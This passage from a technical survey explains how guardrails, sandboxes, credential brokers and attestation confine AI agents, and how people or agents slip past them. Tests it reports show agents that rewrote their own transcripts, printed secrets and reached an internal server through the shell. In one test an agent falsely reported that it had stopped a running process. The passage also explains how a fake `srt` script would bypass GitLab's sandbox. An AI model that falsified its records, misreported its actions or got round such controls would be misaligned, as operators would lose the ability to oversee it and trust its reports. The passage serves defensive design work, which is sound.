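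The history also has to be complete. In Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosted service for agents, the history covers only one session and starts empty in each new one. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the calling program supplies the session identifier, and warns that a limit of this kind is therefore not a security control against a caller who can choose the identifier. If the agent can choose it, the customer-data rule has the same weakness.

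In AgentCore, requests without an identifier fail if the policy engine contains a history-based rule. When someone changes such a rule, AgentCore ends the running sessions, because their histories no longer match the policy. It limits each condition to a 24-hour window, so the customer-data restriction would lapse after a day, even if the agent had saved the records in another file.

InfoQ adds that a company running Dogwood itself needs trusted timestamps and authenticated events, and has to keep each customer's history separate. An agent's own records do not meet these requirements. Li and colleagues found that with approvals switched off, the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts. When a tool returned a false time, the agents in all three products tested accepted it in all 15 runs. The event history and the clock therefore have to be outside the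 agent's control.

Rules about history are also harder to analyse. AWS's automated reasoning tools for Cedar policies do not work on Dogwood's conditions about earlier events, so a company can no longer use the tools to prove, for example, that one rule never makes another pointless. Ray's results suggest that such proofs could still be possible for simple caps and revocation rules.

AWS also wants to add rules about what must eventually happen. A gate that decides immediately can't enforce such rules, by Ray's theorem, so Dogwood would have to hold actions back or only report violations.

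### Credentials the agent never holds

The network gateway in Strands Box also handles secrets. The agent has only a placeholder for each API key that the user configures, and the gateway replaces it with the real key when a request leaves the sandbox. The gateway signs requests to AWS itself. When Li and colleagues asked for a secret, two of the three agents printed their environment variables. An agent that did this in Strands Box would print placeholders for the configured keys.

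Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes a similar design, in which sandboxes add credentials at the network layer. Strands Agents' *Configuring Strands Shell* also describes a similar approach in Strands Shell, a related AWS tool, where a new shell can reach nothing until the developer declares its directories, its permitted web addresses and the credentials for particular requests. Willison (2026) explains that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is an attacker, the user or a model that finds an unexpected path.

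A placeholder prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. If an injected instruction causes the agent to request a payment, the gateway still attaches the real key as long as the policy allows the request. The shop therefore still needs the $100 daily cap or a key that cannot issue large payments.

### Direct file grants and a larger body of trusted code

Strands Box lets the user grant files directly to the agent in a settings file. The operating system enforces the boundary, but reads and writes within it never reach the policy engine or the event history. If the shop grants `customer-data/` directly, the read in step 2 leaves no record, so the gateway allows step 3. No error appears, because each part is working as designed. To apply the rule, the shop has to leave the directory off the list of direct grants, so the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

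Strands Box also depends on more code than a plain sandbox, as Brooker acknowledges. A plain sandbox relies mainly on the operating system, whereas Strands Box also relies on two interpreters and the code that intercepts network protocols. A bug in any of them could let an action bypass the policy. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tests it with large numbers of random inputs. Strands Box is still far from meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify completely. It includes the extra code to get fuller information about more routes.

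Brooker also concedes that Dogwood policies can look hard to read and write. AWS supplies instructions that help coding agents write them. Rules can therefore still be mistranslated, as they can with NOMOS and LeanGuard.

### ActPlane's labels in the kernel

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes its decisions in the Linux kernel. It uses eBPF, a technique for running small programs inside the kernel, to check when a process starts another program, opens or deletes a file, or connects to the network. The kernel part is about 1,800 lines long, which makes it much easier to review than a pair of interpreters.

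ActPlane attaches labels to processes and files to make up for the kernel's lack of information. If a process reads a file of secrets, it acquires that file's label and passes it on to the programs it starts and the files it writes. A rule can then stop any labelled process from connecting to the internet. Unlabelled programs can still connect, whereas Strands Box's customer-data rule stops all web requests. As in CaMeL, though, labels accumulate over a long session and may restrict too much.

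ActPlane can also enforce the order of events. For example, one rule stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The agent can write such rules itself, because it knows which command runs the project's tests. A trusted program can also load rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions to these but not loosen them. This limit holds even if an attacker takes over the agent, though the agent may then leave out the rules it would have written itself.

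Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from real software projects on 190 recorded sessions. Of these, 114 contained a violation, made either through a direct tool call or inside a script. A violation counts as handled only if the control reacted and the agent then complied:

| Control | Violations handled, of 114 | Permitted sessions disrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 |
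| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane with bare refusals | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane with explanations was right in 75.8% of the sessions, compared with 45% to 54% for the others. The controls did about equally well on violations in direct tool calls. ActPlane's lead came from violations inside scripts, which the controls on tool calls often could not detect.

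The explanations matter as much as the placement. ActPlane detected about three quarters of the violations with or without them, but agents complied after 98% of the detections when they received a reason, compared with only 31% when they received a bare refusal. The explanations may also have caused harm, since the same engine disrupted only one permitted session without them. This suggests that a convincing reason attached to an overly broad rule can lead an agent to abandon legitimate work.

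ActPlane still missed 23% of the violations, mainly because a language model had translated some of the rules too narrowly. After the model revised the rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure is optimistic because the model had seen the missed cases before revising the rules, and Zheng and colleagues tested the new rules on the same cases.

Many rules don't suit kernel-level checks. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules for coding agents in the instruction files of 64 projects, and ActPlane can express 607 of them, or 45%. Most of the others concern file contents or the agent's reasoning and style. Two thirds of the clauses translated from the 607 rules only notify the agent, so they support a rule without enforcing it. Another 29% block an action before it happens, and 5% kill the process afterward, which is too late if the action is irreversible.

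A rule that names one program also doesn't match another program that does the same thing, though ActPlane can still check the files and connections the other program uses. With 32 rules loaded and none triggered, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9%. With 100 rules, it slowed a large software build by up to 8.4%. Compatibility may be a bigger obstacle, since Toyoda and colleagues could load ActPlane on only one of the three kernel versions they report trying.

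### Three coding agents and NVIDIA's required controls

Most developers will use the controls that come with their coding agent. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives a practical minimum for judging them. NVIDIA's security testers require three controls, enforced by the operating system:

- Block network connections except to known destinations, so that an injected instruction cannot send data out or let an attacker in.
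- Block writes outside the project folder, because some files there run automatically or redirect other programs.
- Block all changes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the project and even if the user would approve them. These files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these because an application can inspect a command before it runs but cannot control the programs that the command starts.

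Li and colleagues tested the same three boundaries in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, which shows what the scaffold permits whatever a model would choose. Real-model runs with GPT-6.1 Sol supplied the results for the last row. The rows on file writes and settings apply to the mode that skips approvals:

| Action | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
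|---|---|---|---|
| Write outside the project with the file tool | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| The same write through the shell | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Contact an internal server with the built-in fetch tool | Tool checks the address | No such tool | Tool checks the address |
| Contact the same server through the shell | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change the agent's own settings file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

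None of the three met NVIDIA's minimum in these tests. The existing checks belonged to individual tools, so they did not apply to the shell. Li and colleagues showed that the agents could write to their settings files but did not test whether the products would then adopt the changes.

With approvals on, the products differ more. Codex CLI's default mode uses a kernel sandbox, the kind of control NVIDIA asks for. Claude Code asked the user for approval in these tests, although Willison notes that it also has a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. Gemini CLI let the agent change its settings file even in the intermediate mode, which automatically approves only edits.

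When the real model had a reason to contact the internal server, it reached the server in all five runs in Codex CLI, in one of five in Gemini CLI and in none in Claude Code, where it never tried. All three products used the same model, so the difference probably comes from their instructions and tools. Claude Code's result doesn't show that anything would have stopped a request.

In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could. Stopping a background process was also unreliable. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a process that was still running, Codex CLI stopped its process correctly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. A sandbox that confines every process would still limit what a leftover process could do.

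NVIDIA also recommends measures such as using a separate virtual machine, keeping secrets away from the agent, and requiring fresh approval for every action that crosses the sandbox's boundary. It considers one approval inadequate for later actions, much as Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of remembered checks. To limit prompts, it suggests letting the agent work freely on ordinary project files, allowing a short list of necessary exceptions, and asking the user about everything else. Some files stay off limits even if the user approves.

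Strands Box can provide all three required controls, but whether it does depends on how the user sets it up. Its gateway can restrict destinations, and its sandbox can confine writes. But if a user gives the agent direct access to a whole project folder, the agent may be able to change the configuration files inside it, and Dogwood does not control those writes.

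## Binding the people who run the agent

A user of Strands Box can open a whole project folder to the agent with one entry in a settings file. Guardrail libraries have a similar weakness because they restrict the model but not the person who installed them. If a tool guardrail slows the agent down, a developer at the lamp shop can remove it by deleting one line, and the agent will still run. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees reported that teams do leave out safeguards to improve performance.

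### Who can remove a guardrail and who relies on it

The project team writes the agent's configuration, so it can usually remove any check that the configuration switches on. The operator (the company that runs the agent) controls the machines, accounts and keys, and can overrule the team. A user can often switch a coding agent into a mode that skips approvals.

Removing a guardrail can harm people other than the person who removed it. Users who skip approvals on their own laptops mainly risk their own files. A project team that runs an agent without a sandbox puts the whole company's source code and credentials at risk. If a company takes a fact-checking guardrail off its public chatbot, its customers get worse advice and have no way of noticing.

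Three systems each address one of these relationships. A GitLab setting protects a company from its own project teams. A credential broker protects the owner of cloud infrastructure from whoever runs an agent on it. A system from a group at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California gives an outsider evidence about an agent that somebody else runs.

### GitLab's sandbox requirement

GitLab, a platform on which companies store, test and release software, also runs agents in jobs called flows. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, each flow runs inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. The runtime checks every network request against a list of permitted domains, lets the flow write only to its working folder and a temporary folder, and blocks access to the user's SSH keys.

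The sandbox works only if the job has certain operating-system privileges and its Docker image (the package of software the job starts from) contains the runtime. If either is missing, the flow runs anyway by default. The job log shows a warning, but the network rules do not apply, and the agent can reach anything the machine can reach. GitLab acknowledges in its blog post on testing the sandbox that "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected," but it uses this default so that flows keep working.

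People easily miss a warning in a log, especially if nobody started the job. Version 19.6, which GitLab (2026) announced on 19 November, introduced scheduled automations that can start flows in the background every 15 minutes. It also added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes a job fail if it can't create the sandbox. The owner of a company's top-level group can switch the setting on for every project in the group, and the administrator of a company's own GitLab installation can switch it on for every project there. Project teams cannot switch it off in `agent-config.yml`, where they configure their flows.

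The setting makes the sandbox fail-closed and gives the decision to someone outside the project, but GitLab documents a gap. The requirement checks for a command called `srt`, the runtime's name, inside the job. A team that supplies its own image or a setup script also controls what that command does. If a team's flows kept failing because its jobs lacked the necessary privileges, someone could add a short script named `srt` that runs whatever it receives. The job would find the command and start the flow with the agent unconfined.

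A setup script can also do harm directly. According to GitLab's *Configure flow execution*, the script's commands run outside the sandbox, before it starts. They can read all the flow's environment variables, including an access token that belongs to the user who triggered the flow.

GitLab reads the configuration file only from a project's default branch, so a change takes effect only after someone merges it. An agent therefore can't swap the image of the flow it is running in. If the company also requires a second person to review changes to this file, a developer will find it harder to add a workaround, though the reviewer may still approve one.

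A firewall on the machine that runs the jobs, or an equivalent rule in Kubernetes, restricts network access more reliably. It sits outside the job, so it works regardless of what `srt` does, provided that the project team does not also administer the machine. It does not restrict file access, however, and GitLab's *Configure images for flow execution* warns that a flow on a custom image without `srt` can reach the full file system as well as the network.

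GitLab divides authority over the list of permitted domains in another way. In flexible mode, a project can add domains to the administrator's list. In strict mode, a project can block more domains, but GitLab ignores any it adds. GitLab is applying the same principle to tool approvals, which are in beta. A group's owner sets each tool to "allow", "ask" or "deny", and a project can only make that setting stricter. Because the sandbox enforces the domain list, a team that evades the sandbox also evades strict mode.

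### Taking away the power to act

An agent works just as well without the sandbox GitLab requires, so a team has something to gain by getting around the requirement. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design for cloud infrastructure in which the agent depends on the safeguard. The agent holds no credential that can change anything. An admission service checks its proposals and certifies the acceptable ones, and a separate broker carries them out. AWS and Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines) reject changes from any other source. If a team removes the broker from its agent's code, the agent can still read and propose changes, but it can't make them.

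In He and Yu's example, an agent wants to open a firewall port, number 443, to a range of internal addresses:

1. The agent submits a contract, which names the operation, the firewall, the port and the addresses.
2. The admission service tests the contract against company policy and issues a certificate. This contains the contract, the state of the system at that moment, a period of validity, the version of the policy, a revocation number, a single-use number and the service's signature.
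3. The agent's software sends the certificate to the broker with its request, and the broker makes the eight checks listed below.
4. The broker reserves the single-use number in a database.
5. It obtains a temporary credential for this operation on this firewall.
6. A proxy compares the port and addresses with the contract and forwards the request to AWS. The proxy is necessary because AWS's own permissions cannot always express such details.
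7. The broker signs a record of the result.

| Check | The broker refuses if |
|---|---|
| Signature | the admission service did not sign the certificate |
| Match | the request differs from the contract |
| Time | the certificate has expired |
| Policy | the company has changed its policy since admission |
| Revocation | someone has raised the company-wide revocation number |
| Drift | the live system has changed too much since admission |
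| Replay | somebody has already used the certificate |
| Scope | neither the platform nor a proxy can enforce one of the contract's limits |

Raising the revocation number cancels every outstanding certificate at once. The drift check deals with outdated approvals. If the company has shut down that part of the network since step 2, the broker refuses to open the port.

Requiring a certificate has no force if people can make the same changes with other credentials. On AWS, He and Yu therefore use organisation-wide rules that deny risky changes unless the request comes from the broker or from a session the broker issued. In Kubernetes, agents' accounts cannot create, change or delete protected resources, and a further check rejects any change without the number of a valid certificate. Administrators of these controls can still remove them, but the project team cannot. People with emergency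 credentials can also bypass the certificates, so He and Yu keep these credentials away from agents and require a record of each use.

He and Yu timed the broker over 5,000 trials. It added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change on AWS. Most of that time went to querying the live system and obtaining the credential. Their conclusion gives the AWS figure as about 195 milliseconds. The difference matches the gap between the two times the paper reports for obtaining an AWS credential, 46.7 and 105.2 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible for a firewall change.

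In security tests, the broker rejected all 9,000 faulty requests, 1,000 for each of nine kinds of fault, such as a certificate that had already been used or a port that differed from the contract. In 50 simulated crashes, no change happened twice. Revocations took effect within 5.2 seconds, because the broker checks the current number every five seconds. If it gets no answer, it starts refusing all requests once its last answer is five seconds old.

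All nine faults concern requests that reach the broker, and most correspond directly to one of its checks. He and Yu report no test in which an agent calls AWS with a forgotten key, although refusing such calls distinguishes this design from a gate like SoundGate, which a developer can bypass by leaving a tool unwrapped. The claim that these calls would be refused is credible, since cloud platforms routinely enforce permissions of this kind. But it depends on each company finding and withdrawing every old key, which He and Yu acknowledge is hard in an established system.

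The design has other drawbacks. If the broker goes down, no agent can make changes. When He and Yu allowed no drift, not even an edited description, the broker refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. Temporary AWS credentials last at least 15 minutes, so a thief could use stolen ones for that long within their limits. If the admission service certifies a harmful change, the broker carries it out.

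### Proving to an outsider that a guardrail ran

A customer who chats with another company's agent cannot configure that company's cloud account. The company may advertise a guardrail and then skip it, and it will rarely let outsiders inspect its prompts. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this with remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware or the cloud platform vouches for the program it is running. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot alter unnoticed. The proof works as follows:

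1. **Measurement.** The developer loads a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail and its settings. The platform computes a hash $m$ of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The developer then loads the private agent. It arrives after the measurement, so it doesn't affect $m$ and can stay secret.
3. A user sends a message $x$. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail, produces a response $r$ and computes a second hash, $d=\text{Hash}(x,r)$.
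4. **Signing.** The platform puts $m$ and $d$ into a document and signs it with a key that the developer cannot reach.
5. **Verification.** The user computes the fingerprint of the published wrapper and compares it with $m$, recomputes $d$ from the conversation, and checks the signature against the platform's public certificate.

The developer can still delete the guardrail and the agent will answer, but the fingerprint will no longer match. Jin and colleagues simulated this ten times by changing a line of the guardrail's code. They also altered 100 signed documents and 100 responses. Verification detected every change.

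Jin and colleagues built the system on AWS for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to messaging services. Answers and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. The paper gives an average of 34%, although its four measurements average 30%. Producing a proof took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, because the isolated area has to hold a whole operating system in memory. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which a business could easily afford.

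A valid proof leaves several things open:

- The guardrail makes mistakes. Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier in the tests, recognised only 54% of unsafe content.
- The developer may be the attacker. The guardrail has to be public, so a dishonest developer can look for wording that gets past it and hide that wording in the private agent.
- The wrapper may have flaws. An agent that can run commands inside the isolated area might disable the guardrail after the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text prompts from the developer, not code.
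- Outside services are not part of the measurement. In the tests, both the agent's model and Llama Guard itself ran elsewhere. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but the user has to trust that service to run the right model.
- The user has to trust AWS to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key.

In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token and requests a proof of the answer. The proof in this version covers the response but not the question, so a dishonest developer could present a genuine "No" as the answer to a different question. Jin and colleagues write that the proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

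The proof also has no effect unless someone asks for it and refuses to deal with agents that lack it. By itself, it prevents a false claim about a guardrail, but not an unguarded action. A payment service could enforce the guardrail by accepting requests only from agents with a valid proof. An operator who deleted the guardrail could then no longer pay through that service, just as a team that removes the broker can no longer change a firewall. Jin and colleagues did not build such a system.

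### Licences, contracts and procurement conditions

A company can also forbid the removal of a guardrail in writing. This creates a duty, but it doesn't stop anything from happening:

| | Who might remove the guardrail | Who relies on it | What happens if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab's requirement | Project team | The company | The job fails, unless the team supplies its own `srt` |
| Execution broker | Whoever runs the agent | Owner of the infrastructure | The agent can't change anything |
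| Proof-of-Guardrail | The agent's developer | Outside user | The agent works, but its proofs no longer match |
| Contract or licence | The party that made the promise | The other party | The agent works as before, and the other party can seek a remedy afterwards |

Many licences don't even create the duty. Ten of the fourteen well-known agent systems in Liu's table have an MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, and both licences allow anyone to change the code, including the guardrails.

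Contracts are more promising, because the buyer can write the conditions. In the United Nations University report, Liu wants public institutions to look beyond benchmark scores when they buy an agent and ask whether they can inspect what it did, interrupt it safely and replace its supplier. They should also demand more assurance for riskier agents, so an agent that writes to a database would need more than one that only reads internal documents.

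Liu also proposes that institutions approve the model, the scaffold's configuration and the application separately. At present, approving a model may implicitly approve any scaffold around it. With separate approvals, a team that deleted a guardrail would need a new approval even though the model had not changed. Liu wants institutions to record any safeguard they leave out as an accepted risk, so an administrator who left GitLab's sandbox optional would have to put that decision in writing. A careless or dishonest team could still ignore both procedures, but it could no longer claim that it left out a safeguard by mistake.

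Liu proposes that institutions treat plug-ins and tool wrappers like any other software they obtain from outside, with reviews, version numbers and, where feasible, signed manifests that list a component's contents. A signature alone only helps people detect a change, but it could become part of an enforcement mechanism if the scaffold refused to load any component whose signature didn't match. A project team then couldn't quietly swap a guarded refund tool for an unguarded one, as long as it also couldn't edit the scaffold to remove the check.

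A contract or an employment rule can bind people whom the technical mechanisms don't constrain, such as the administrator who controls the AWS rules and the engineer who holds an emergency credential. It can also cover conduct that no gate can check, such as telling customers promptly about an incident. Its main weakness is that the other party may never learn of a breach. A contract that requires a proof with every response would help, because a missing or mismatched proof would reveal the breach at once.

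### The case for letting operators change guardrails

A guardrail that nobody can change can't be corrected. The baggage gate in Reddy and colleagues' airline tests, for example, mostly blocked changes it should have allowed. An airline that could not edit this gate would have to turn customers away until the supplier fixed it. Operators also change guardrails to make them stricter. OpenAI's Guardrails package treats a broken check as a pass by default, and a bank would want to reverse that.

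Suppliers can't anticipate every institution's needs. Liu gives the example of a humanitarian agency whose agent sorts case reports in several languages. The agency might want the agent to refuse reports in languages it handles poorly. It might also want two people to approve any action that affects someone's status. Institutions with few engineers often depend on hosted agents they can't inspect or modify, so Liu calls for open reference scaffolds that such institutions can "inspect, adapt and use".

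Some of this freedom is harmless to those who rely on a guardrail. Hooks let an institution add its own rules without changing the core program, and GitLab's strict mode lets a project block more domains. But the airline needs to loosen its baggage gate, and a rule that allowed only tightening would prevent that. Someone must have the authority to relax a guardrail, but it should not be anyone who can pass the resulting harm on to others. Users can reasonably decide for their own laptops, but a project team should need the company's agreement before it runs an agent without a sandbox.

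Neither the broker nor the attestation prevents the operator from changing its software. He and Yu assume that the agent and everything around it may be hostile, so an operator can rewrite the whole scaffold without gaining any power over the infrastructure. Under Proof-of-Guardrail, an operator can publish a modified guardrail with a new fingerprint, and users decide whether to accept it. Fixing a bug also changes the fingerprint, which slows repairs because users who insist on the old version will reject the corrected one until they or someone they trust has reviewed it.
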